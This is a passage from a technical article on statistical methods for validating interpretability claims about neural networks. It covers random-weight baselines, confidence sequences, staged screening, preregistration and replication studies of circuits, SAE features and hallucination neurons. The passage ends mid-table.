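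In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that their field has a similar problem, and that correcting for the number of tests won't solve it. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran it on 300 film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on reviews it wasn't trained on.

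The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so that finding was pure noise. A random network does contain information about its input, because words such as "dreadful" and "superb" still produce different activations after passing through random layers. The probe's accuracy is therefore real, but it is not evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment.

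To separate the two, Méloux and colleagues apply the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and compare the results. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If a probe on the trained network is 80% accurate and 3 of 100 random copies reach 80%, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. They tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time:

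- For sentiment in BERT, the trained network beat guessing at every layer, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies.
- For parts of speech in BERT, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.
- For the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M, the raw token embeddings, which the copies kept, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the random ones and were clearly ahead by the end.

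In the third case, the trained model seems to build a representation of space, but much of what a probe finds was already there before the first layer. A null result in this test is also limited evidence. The outer layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech, but the test did not detect that training added any.

The number of random copies limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 copies, it cannot fall below 1/101, or 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of 0.0042 or lower, so no layer could pass, however good its probe. Passing would take at least 239 copies, and the same correction for 16,384 separate features would take more than 300,000.

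Méloux and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and recovered features that looked interpretable. A clear theme in a feature's examples is therefore not good evidence that the model learned the concept. The theme may come from the text, even if the model's layers do little more than scramble it. An SAE trained on a copy of the same model with randomized weights gives the proper baseline for how often clear themes appear.

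Méloux and colleagues rightly call fixing these artefacts "a very low bar". Nearly anything that training put into a network, including information that later layers ignore, will distinguish it from a random one. Passing the test doesn't show which of several explanations is correct, or whether the component affects the behaviour. Comparisons with a partly trained model, or with a model in which only some layers have random weights, are more demanding. For the company, the most useful comparison would be with the same model fine-tuned without the dialogues, because the dialogues can't have caused a feature that appears in both models.

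### Random circuits

The same formula works for circuits, with random circuits in place of random networks. Suppose a proposed circuit of 20 attention heads recovers 82% of the behaviour, and 4 of 999 random sets of 20 heads recover at least as much. Then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5/1,000, so the circuit is unusually good for its size. Shi and colleagues developed formal tests of circuit claims in 2024, and Méloux and colleagues regard those tests as a forerunner of their own.

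This p-value is valid only if the researcher did not choose the circuit by searching on the same prompts. If she generates 100,000 circuits at random and keeps the best, it will nearly always beat all 999 random circuits in the comparison, partly by luck on those prompts. Measuring the chosen circuit and the random ones on held-out prompts removes this luck. She can also run the whole search on networks with random weights and compare the best circuits, to learn whether the search found something specific to the trained model.

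The random circuits also need to be comparable to the proposed one. If the proposed circuit is a connected path from input to output and the random ones are scattered connections that don't link the two, almost any connected path will outperform them. Oskin's comparison with a simple ranking showed that a method can easily beat random sets without beating an obvious alternative.

### Intervals that survive repeated checking

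Optional stopping needs a different remedy, because researchers often don't know in advance how many times they will check the data. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) is designed for this situation. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as recovery after a patch, averaged over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions.

If the researcher fixes the number of interventions n beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with a margin of

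√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. For a margin of ±0.05 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so she needs 738 interventions. The formula holds whatever the distribution of scores, which makes it cautious. Testing many candidates raises the cost only slowly. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 circuits, δ becomes 0.00005 and each circuit needs 2,120 interventions, less than three times as many.

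The guarantee applies to one look, after all 738. If the researcher looks after every ten interventions and stops when the interval suits her, each look is another opportunity for error, and the total can exceed 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. She can then stop whenever she likes. The simplest version divides the 5% among all possible sample sizes, allowing an error of

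δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

at size n. These amounts add up to 0.05 over all n. Substituting δₙ into the earlier formula gives a margin of ±0.109 after 738 interventions, and reaching ±0.05 takes 4,172.

Asiaee reduces this burden with a method based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and, after each score, multiplies her money by 1 + λ(score − m), where she chooses λ from the earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that her money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher therefore rejects m if her money reaches 20, and the interval consists of the values not yet rejected. When scores vary little, the researcher can reject wrong values quickly. If every score is 0.97 and λ is 0.5, the gambler's money for m = 0.90 grows by 3.5% each time and reaches 20 units after 88 interventions.

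Asiaee tested the sequences in 500 repetitions of an experiment, checking the interval after every ten interventions and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The sequences contained the true value at least as often as the stated rate. The test did not measure how often a fixed interval would have missed the true value under the same procedure.

Asiaee then tested circuits for the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small by restoring each circuit's activations in corrupted runs. The table shows how many interventions it took to establish, with 95% confidence, that average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95. The limit was 2,000 interventions.

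| Circuit | 0.95, betting | 0.90, betting | 0.90, simple sequence | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 840 | 110 | Not reached | 0.964 |
| 7 heads | 1,545 | 118 | Not reached | 0.959 |
| 9 heads | 413 | 104 | 1,973 | 0.970 |
| 11 heads | 369 | 104 | 1,954 | 0.971 |
| 13 heads | 357 | 102 | 1,875 | 0.972 |

After 2,000 interventions, the margin was about ±0.07 for the simple sequence and ±0.005 for betting. The smaller margin is enough to show that the 13-head circuit is better than the 7-head one, but not to separate the three largest circuits, so ranking those three by their estimates would reflect noise. A comparison is more sensitive if it runs two circuits on the same inputs and interventions and analyses the difference in each pair. In such a comparison, two compressed versions of Asiaee's digit-recognition network differed by 3.3 percentage points. The margin was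 ±6.7 points for the simple sequence and ±1.6 for betting, so only the betting margin is small enough to show a real difference.

CIF also lets a researcher deliberately test more of the interventions on which she expects an explanation to fail. The plain average would then understate how well the explanation does on the population she described, so CIF weights each score by the intervention's probability in that population divided by its probability in the actual sample. An intervention sampled twice as often as it should be gets a weight of one half. In two of Asiaee's tests, targeted sampling needed more interventions than ordinary random sampling. Showing that one explanation was poor took a median of 118 interventions when the sampling adapted to earlier failures, and 88 when it was random. Showing that another was good took 3,800 with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with random sampling.

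None of this protects against a badly chosen intervention. Asiaee states that CIF addresses estimation, not identification, so it can give a narrow interval for the effect of a patch that activates a dormant pathway. The GPT-2 figures also measure only whether each circuit is sufficient, so other heads may be able to do the same job as the three that gave a recovery of 0.964.

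## How does staged screening take a candidate from search to confirmation?

A precise test of one component can take hundreds or thousands of interventions, so a researcher with 10,000 SAE features to consider can't test them all this way. In staged screening, the researcher puts most of the effort into the few that look promising. They rank all the candidates with a score that takes little compute, retest the top ones on new data, and run an intervention with matched controls on those that pass. Someone else then repeats the test, ideally on another model or dataset.

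Each stage uses data that no earlier stage has touched, and the researcher fixes its rules before looking at them.

| Stage | Data | Fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | Exploration messages | The candidates, the score and how many go through |
| Retest | A second set of messages | The surviving candidates, the expected direction of each effect and the pass mark |
| Intervention | A third set | The replacement value, the metric, the controls and the smallest effect that counts |
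| Outside repeat | New data, a new seed or a new model | The whole procedure, in enough detail for another team to run it |

If the researcher changes the replacement value because she dislikes the intervention's result, the third set becomes exploration data, and she needs a fresh set to test the change.

Geneticists made this design common in the 2000s, when it was expensive to measure hundreds of thousands of genetic variants in thousands of people. They measured every variant in some of the participants, then only the most promising variants in the rest.

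### A funnel with 10,000 candidates

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 features affect validation. The screen detects 80% of real effects and wrongly passes 1% of the other features. The confirmation uses independent data, detects 90% of real effects and has the same 1% false-positive rate.

| | Real | False | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| After the screen | 16 | about 100 | 14% |
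| After the confirmation | about 14 | about 1 | 94% |

The false positive rates multiply, so a feature with no effect has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both stages. The detection rates multiply too, so a real feature has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of passing both. Confirmation can't recover the four real features that the screen missed, so it often makes sense to use a lenient screen. Allowing a 5% false positive rate in the screen would raise its detection rate to about 93%, and the final list would hold about 17 real features and 5 false ones. However, about 520 features would need confirmation instead of 116.

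### Errors that both stages share

Multiplying the error rates assumes that false candidates pass each stage independently. Suppose that distressed users write longer messages, and that 50 of the 9,980 irrelevant features respond to length. If both stages compare activations on distressed and neutral messages, these 50 look like real features. About 40 pass the screen and 36 of those pass the confirmation, so the final list has 14 real features and 37 false ones. Collecting more messages of the same kind makes this worse, because all 50 would pass a more sensitive test.

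Genetic studies faced the same problem with ancestry. If patients were more likely than healthy participants to come from one population, variants common in that population could pass both stages without affecting the disease. In the validation example, comparing messages of equal length would fix the problem. An intervention would also fix it, by showing that changing these features doesn't change the replies. But retesting an intervention on new messages can also miss a flaw, because a patch that opens a dormant route will work equally well on them.

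### Cheap screens and what they miss

The usual cheap screen for components is attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the output at the original activation:

predicted effect = gradient · (replacement activation − original activation)

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every component at once, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each.

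The estimate is poor where the output is far from linear in the activation. Suppose the probability of a validating reply is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is a feature's activation, and a is 6 on the bereavement message. The probability is then 99.8%, and setting the feature to zero lowers it to 50%. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025. Attribution patching therefore predicts a fall of 1.5 percentage points instead of 49.8, so a screen could easily discard the feature.

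*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that attribution patching's predictions can even be negatively correlated with the measured effects in a fully trained model. McCann trained a 104,000-parameter transformer on sequences of brackets, using five seeds, and compared the predictions with the effect of replacing each component's activation with its average. The correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. In Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05, and the predictions were 10 to 100 times too small. McCann attributes the poor predictions to gradients becoming small and noisy as training converges.

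These correlations are imprecise, since they cover ten components per seed in the small model and six layers in Pythia. McCann also measured effects on the loss, which is nearly flat when a model is almost always right. The logit difference doesn't level off in the same way, and gradient methods that used it did well on several language models in the MIB benchmark. Attribution patching can still be useful, but a researcher should check its ranking on her own model and metric before relying on it.

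Integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the two activations, correlated with the measured effects at 0.98 or higher in both of McCann's models. This close match is expected and so isn't independent evidence of accuracy, because the average slope times the distance between the activations equals the exact change, apart from the error of sampling only some points. McCann's version takes 32 gradient calculations per component, while ablation takes one run, so using it as a screen saves no computation, unlike the versions in MIB, which share their calculations among many connections.

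To check a screen, the researcher can run exact patches on a few hundred candidates from all parts of the ranking and see whether the patches rank them in the same order as the screen. This would expose a ranking that is mostly noise or reversed, but it would probably not find the individual real features that the screen rejected. In the funnel, 4 of the 9,884 rejected features are real, so a random sample of 300 rejects has only a 12% chance of including any of them.

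Screens for training data can miss real causes in other ways. Influence scores can miss documents that substitute for one another, and probe and judge scores can miss data that teach the behaviour without resembling it. Since the two kinds of score tend to fail for different reasons, keeping documents that rank highly on *either* should lose fewer real causes than relying on one.

### Features of a neutrino model

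IceCube is a detector in Antarctica that records flashes of light from neutrinos passing through the ice. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network that works out a neutrino's direction from these flashes. They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets. They used 75% to train an SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate features, 6% to retest them and 2% for interventions. A feature had to meet three criteria:

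- **Association:** It distinguishes two kinds of event, such as clean and noisy ones. A random event of the right kind must activate it more than a random event of the other kind at least 75% of the time.
- **Selectivity:** It still distinguishes them when the events match in brightness, number of light pulses and direction.
- **Causal relevance:** Removing it changes the output by a set minimum, and by at least two standard deviations more than removing each of 20 features that are active about equally often does on average.

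From the SAE's 1,024 features, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues list the 13 leading candidates for clean or noisy events. Two passed the association and selectivity tests, and they kept a third as a secondary feature although it scored below 75%. They rejected nine. The remaining one failed the selectivity test, but they tested it by intervention anyway.

That feature mattered most for reconstructing direction. Removing it increased the error by 15.0° on bright, clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Removing the best validated feature increased the error by 0.03°, about the same as removing a control. If the study had intervened only on validated features, it would have missed its largest effect. But moving the unvalidated feature in either direction from its normal value made the reconstruction worse, which looks more like general damage than the use of a particular concept.

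Whether the best validated feature passed the causal test also depended on the output. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second small network on the same activations to predict the size of the error in direction. Removing the feature raised that prediction by about 36%, far more than removing the controls did. The same feature had failed the test for a different output, so a protocol has to specify the output before the intervention begins.

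Separating the data into five sets protects against features that score well by chance, but not against quirks of the simulation, because all five sets came from the same simulated sample.

### Thirty-six candidates and one survivor

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested whether a language model represents an operation such as "next" in a form that carries over from numbers to letters. Shan took the difference between the model's activations on two questions, such as "What comes before 3?" and "What comes after 3?", and added it to the activations in a run where the model had to name the letter after "i". If the difference encodes the change of operation, the answer should move from "j" towards "h".

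Shan combined two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol systems and six changes of operation to get 36 candidates. Shan fixed the candidates, the controls and the pass marks before looking at the confirmation data. The controls included 32 random directions of the same size, the difference for a wrong operation, and four patches that should change nothing. A candidate qualified for testing only if the model could already do the task, with at least 14 correct answers out of 16 for each operation in each symbol system. To pass, it needed a positive effect on all 12 measures and a corrected p-value of at most 0.05.

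| | Candidates | Qualified | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction data | 36 | 12 | 5 |
| Confirmation data | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 36 | – | 1 |

Only one of the five candidates that passed on the construction data passed again. Two of the others no longer qualified because the model made too many mistakes, so Shan could not test their effects. The other two had p-values of 0.003 and 0.011, and failed only because Shan corrected for all 36 candidates again. With truly new data, Shan would have needed to correct only for the five that had passed on the construction data. All three that Shan could test would then have met the p-value criterion, with corrected values of about 0.001, 0.012 and 0.032. A staged design loses much of its advantage if the last stage corrects for every candidate in the original search.

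The candidate that survived screening moved the model 55% of the way to the new answer on average. The wrong operation moved it 29% of the way, so about half of the effect wasn't specific to the operation.

Shan then repeated the test on the surviving candidate with a different software package and obtained the same 12 estimates, confidence intervals and p-values. This is good evidence against a coding error, but it adds no evidence about other inputs or models because the second run used the same model, layers and prompts.

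### Four conditions in models of brain signals

EEG recordings measure electrical activity at the scalp, and doctors have long summarised them with hand-crafted features such as the power in a frequency band. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested whether three neural networks use 63 of these features in five medical tasks, for a total of 945 combinations. A combination counted as causal if it met four conditions:

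1. On validation data, a probe can predict the feature from the network's activations, and does so better than it predicts shuffled or random targets.
2. Removing the directions that carry the feature lowers performance on test data, with a 95% confidence interval above zero.
3. The result passes a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the 63 features for that network and task.
4. The drop is larger than the drop from removing random directions.

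Of the 847 combinations that passed the probe stage and reached the intervention, 648 (77%) met all four conditions, a much higher share than in the other two protocols. The networks may use most of these features, but the conditions are lenient in ways that could inflate the count. The drop only has to exceed the drop from removing random directions, by any margin. The study also ran interventions based on shuffled and random targets, but these didn't affect the verdict.

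The study also has no selectivity test. Many of the 63 features are closely related, so removing one can remove part of another that the network actually uses. The study checked that near-duplicates didn't distort its totals for families of features, but that didn't change which individual features counted as causal.

The p-values are also coarse. They come from 128 resamples of the test data, so none can be lower than 1/129, or about 0.008. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit doesn't reach that level until the tenth of 63 ranks, so no feature can pass unless at least ten have p-values that low. If a network relied heavily on one feature and ignored the rest, the test would therefore miss that feature.

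### Preregistration

Freezing a protocol is more convincing when readers can check that it happened. Shan recorded the choices in an audit trail that outsiders can't inspect. In a preregistration, researchers record the measure, the analysis and the pass mark in a dated document before they see the results, and publish it with the study.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, preregistered a test of feature absorption. An SAE might ideally give "apple", "banana" and "pear" a feature each, but it may represent them all with one feature for "fruit" instead. Separate features for k active members cost λk in sparsity penalty, where λ is the penalty per feature. A single feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, where α measures how far each member lies from the shared direction. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

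λ > α²k / (k − 1)

Families with a higher threshold should show less absorption, so threshold and absorption should be negatively correlated. Under the registered rule, a correlation of −0.6 or lower would support the prediction, and one above −0.3 would count against it.

To measure absorption, Zhang and colleagues recorded how often the members of a family had the same top SAE feature. Across 50 families in Pythia-160M, the correlation between this rate and the threshold was +0.41, a clear failure. The likely cause was family size. In a family of K members, one feature comes top for about 1/K of them by chance, which is 25% for a family of four and 10% for a family of ten. The researchers had also used K in place of k in the threshold, and K/(K − 1) falls from 1.33 to 1.11 over the same range. Because both numbers shrink as families grow, they can correlate positively even if the theory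 is irrelevant.

The same thing seems to have happened in a planned repeat on Pythia-410M, where the correlation was +0.49. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to family size too, but they give inconsistent accounts of how much the correction changed the correlation. If their theory had predicted a *positive* correlation, this artefact could have been mistaken for a replicated finding.

They then developed a measure that compares how well the SAE's directions match the family as a whole with how well they match its individual members. They chose the measure's details using the original 50 families, then applied it unchanged to families they hadn't used before. The table gives correlations after allowing for family size.

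| Layer | Original families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 |

When the researchers replaced the members of each new family with words from other families, none of 500 random versions gave a correlation as strong. This is good evidence that the pattern holds for new families in the same model and SAE. But the registered test still failed. The researchers chose the second measure after that failure, and they computed it differently at the two layers. Because they published the original plan and its outcome, readers can take the failure into account. Without the preregistration, they could have reported only the new measure, and the theory would have seemed to pass its first test.

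### Splitting a fixed budget

A researcher with a fixed number of runs has to decide how many to use for the search. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the one real feature came first only 35% of the time when she split 400 messages evenly between the two steps. She does much better if she keeps the top 20 features and uses all the remaining runs on them. Testing 1,000 features on 400 messages takes 400,000 runs, which she could divide in several ways. As before, the real feature has an effect of 8 percentage points.

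| Messages per feature in the screen | Messages per survivor in the confirmation | Chance that the real feature survives the screen | 95% margin in the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15,000 | 48% | ±0.6 points |
| 200 | 10,000 | 78% | ±0.8 points |
| 300 | 5,000 | 92% | ±1.1 points |
| 380 | 1,000 | 97% | ±2.5 points |

With 300 messages in the screen, she has a 92% chance of keeping the real feature and can still measure its effect to within about a point. Most of the budget should go to the screen here, because only 20 features are left to test in the confirmation. This assumes she has 5,000 suitable messages. If messages are scarce, the screen should use fewer.

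She could also combine the data from both stages. In 2006, Skol and colleagues showed that this detects more real variants in two-stage genetic studies than treating the second stage as a separate replication. But the screening data are subject to the winner's curse, so the combined analysis needs its own significance threshold. The confirmation data alone give a simpler, unbiased estimate of the effect.

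### When each confirmation is a training run

For claims about training data, confirming even a few candidates can use up the available training runs. Suppose the company has divided its fine-tuning data into 50 slices and can do 80 training runs. The validation rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and one slice raises the rate by 6 points.

Removing one slice at a time is wasteful, because each run provides information about only one slice. The company could instead train 40 models, each on a random half of the slices. Every slice is then present in about 20 models and absent from about 20. With N runs and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of

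2σ / √N = 2 × 4 / √40 = 1.3 points

The 6-point effect is more than four times as large, so the slice responsible will almost certainly rank in the top three. In practice the estimates will be somewhat noisier, because the other slices also vary from run to run and may have their own effects.

The company can use the other 40 runs for confirmation, with new seeds. For each of the top three slices, it trains ten models without that slice. It also trains ten models without a randomly chosen slice, as a matched control. The standard error of each comparison is 4 × √(2/10), or 1.8 points. After a correction for three comparisons, the company has about an 83% chance of confirming the 6-point effect.

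How the company divides the data matters as much as the number of runs. If 50 influential documents are spread evenly across 50 slices, removing any one slice has almost no effect. The company can use influence or probe scores beforehand to group similar suspected documents in the same slice.

A slice can pass the screen and fail the confirmation if another slice teaches the same behaviour. Suppose two slices each teach the model to validate. In the screen, about half of the models that lack one of them also lack the other, so each slice appears to have an effect. In the confirmation, the company removes only one at a time, and the model still learns the behaviour from the other. To catch this, the company should reserve some confirmation runs for removing the top three slices together, and compare them with a control that removes three random slices of the same total size.

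## Do the findings hold when the analysis is repeated?

Even when a candidate passes its confirmation, the result comes from one team's code, prompts and model. Repeating the analysis tests how much the finding depends on these choices. Five kinds of repeat are common, and a failure means something different in each.

| Repeat | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same code and data | Only the computer and software versions | A bug, a missing file or an unrecorded setting |
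| Resampled data | Which prompts the analysis uses | The first result depended on a few prompts, or there were too few |
| New seed | The random choices in training the SAE, or in training the model itself | The component is one of several that could have turned up |
| New model | Size, architecture or training data | The finding has a narrow scope, though it may be right about the first model |
| New team | The people, and usually the code, prompts and model too | Any of the above, or a choice that the first team didn't write down |

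Even rerunning the same analysis on the same model can give a different result. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, reports that changes in the software used to run a model moved the main probability from 0.777 to 0.687, although the weights were identical. Getting the same result from a rerun is only weak evidence for a finding, because a bug in the script would affect both runs.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same result. Two teams might each find ten neurons that predict validation, but not the same ten. That supports the claim that a few neurons can predict the behaviour, but not a claim about any particular neuron. To compare sets of components, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 15, the index is 15/25, or 0.6.

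### Circuits from resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the stability of circuits found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method that did well in the benchmark with a planted circuit. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were choosing a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

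In their main test, a bootstrap, they built a new dataset of the same size by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and then searched for the circuit again. They did this 100 times. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap (Jaccard) | Mean circuit error |
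|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Resampling the original prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones. One likely reason is that a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so its averages are noisier. The rows also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb prompts, and the circuits for that task were poor in at least one model.

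Some of the instability comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small without the gradient approximation, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half the mean. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

This variation between prompts is less damaging than it sounds, because a circuit depends on averages over many prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify a connection with a large effect, but not to rank two connections whose effects differ by 5%. The connections with the largest effects could therefore appear in the circuit every time the analysis is repeated, while those near the cut-off appear only sometimes. The Jaccard index counts every connection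 equally, so it can't distinguish this from changes throughout the circuit, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

Changing the method's settings can replace most of a circuit. For the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10. Their circuit errors were almost equal, at 19% and 20%, but they shared only 3 of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, since the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Still, seven of the smaller circuit's ten connections were missing from the larger one. We would expect this if several circuits fit the same behaviour, although more prompts might have brought the two closer.

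The same model's circuits for choosing names are worse evidence. Two of them shared only one connection, but neither matched the full model well, each disagreeing with it on 69% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. This standard is demanding for small circuits, because two circuits of five connections that differ in only one have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

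### Features and heads from a new seed

An SAE starts from random weights, so a researcher can train another on the same activations with a new seed and see whether the same features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in another. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the direction used to rebuild the activation.

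Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear labels that predicted where they would be active, so a convincing label doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear again when another SAE is trained.

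Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Most of these SAEs used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each input. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation, as in the formula near the start, were more stable. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this type on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. The overlap fell when SAEs had more features and rose with longer training.

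Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Most features came back either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because Gerasimov's team compared only the rebuilding directions, and the models and SAE sizes differed.

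The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, also contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still damaged the predictions much less. Labels for the unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often (38.9% against 11.3%).

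One SAE can lack a feature that another SAE found and still represent the information that feature carried. Suppose one SAE describes part of the activation with three features that point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another describes the same part with features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set consists of perpendicular directions of length 1 and spans the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between features from different sets is 2/3, so none of them would count as shared.

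Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2, where the unstable features pointed in different directions in each SAE but together covered much the same region of activation space. So if the "emotional validation" feature didn't reappear when the SAE was retrained with a new seed, the researcher could ablate the region around it before giving up on the claim. If that changed the model's behaviour, it would support a claim about the region, not about the original feature.

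Retraining an SAE with a new seed doesn't change the language model, so to find out whether a component would form again, an experimenter has to retrain the model itself with a new seed. Few groups can afford this, but researchers have released nine extra training runs for each of five small Pythia models, the largest with 410 million parameters.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) used Pythia to study how models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main version of Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 gave an average of 0.76 of its attention to the adjective when processing the noun. This attention rose during training at about the same time as the model's ability to distinguish the meanings, and ablating the heads the study identified made the model worse at the task. However, these heads were less reliable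 when extra words separated the adjective from the noun, or when a verb supplied the clue. In Pythia-410M, several heads remained reliable despite such changes.

Rivière and Trott then repeated the analysis of training across all the seeds of the smaller model. This kind of repeat requires searching each model for a head that does the same job, because heads within a layer have no natural order and nothing in training forces a function to develop in the same layer each time. The claim that "the model develops a head that attends to the adjective" could therefore hold for every seed, while "head 2 in layer 3 attends to the adjective" can only describe one set of weights. The arithmetic experiments showed the same difference between claims about whole kinds of text and claims about individual blocks of training data.

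### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a tiny share of a model's neurons predict when it will hallucinate, or give a false answer as if it were true, and that changing these neurons changes the model's behaviour. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches).

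They asked each question ten times and kept only those that the model always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the activity of 348,160 neurons. An L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights, pushed nearly all the weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero weights, between two and nine for each model and dataset, were the "hallucination neurons".

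Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for such claims. The table gives the results for Gemma, except the comparison with random neurons, which needs more explanation. For TriviaQA, they applied most of these diagnostics to a second run of the experiment that selected ten neurons.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons that were not selected | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 |
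| Overlap between bootstrap datasets | Mean below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Overlap with the top neurons under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Comparison with random neurons from the same layers | No larger effect | See below |
| Overlap between datasets or models | Near zero | 4, 1 and 0 neurons shared between pairs of datasets |

The poor results in the top three rows probably have the same cause. Suppose two neurons carry almost the same signal, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half, so small quirks of the dataset determine which neuron keeps a weight. The L1 classifier can therefore predict well every time the analysis is repeated but select different neurons. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so splitting the weight equally reduces the penalty from 1 to ½, and the classifier spreads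 the weight over both neurons.

The bootstrap result is also imprecise, because Cavus and colleagues used only five datasets. They report that the four neurons shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ are far more than chance would produce, but by chance they mean drawing neurons at random from all 348,160. Almost any two classifiers that respond to the same property of an answer, even its length, would pass that test.

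When the analysis was repeated, the classifiers still predicted hallucination better than chance for both models on all three datasets. They also worked on datasets they hadn't been trained on. The one trained on NQ-Open did well on BioASQ, even though the two datasets had no selected neurons in common. This suggests that the signal is spread over many neurons and that each classifier uses a few of them.

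Cavus and colleagues say that prediction was better than in the original study on two datasets, but they compare different measures. They report how far the AUROC exceeds 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one. The original figures are gains in accuracy. For TriviaQA, they compare an AUROC gain of 0.311 with an accuracy gain of 0.149. The two measures can differ a lot. On NQ-Open, MedGemma's classifier had an AUROC gain of 0.112 but a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and correct answers) of only 53.2%. Dropping every question with mixed answers also made the task easier.

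The causal claim is even weaker. Cavus and colleagues switched the selected neurons off or doubled their activity, and measured how many of 500 questions the model answered correctly, using five random seeds.

| Model and questions | No change | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
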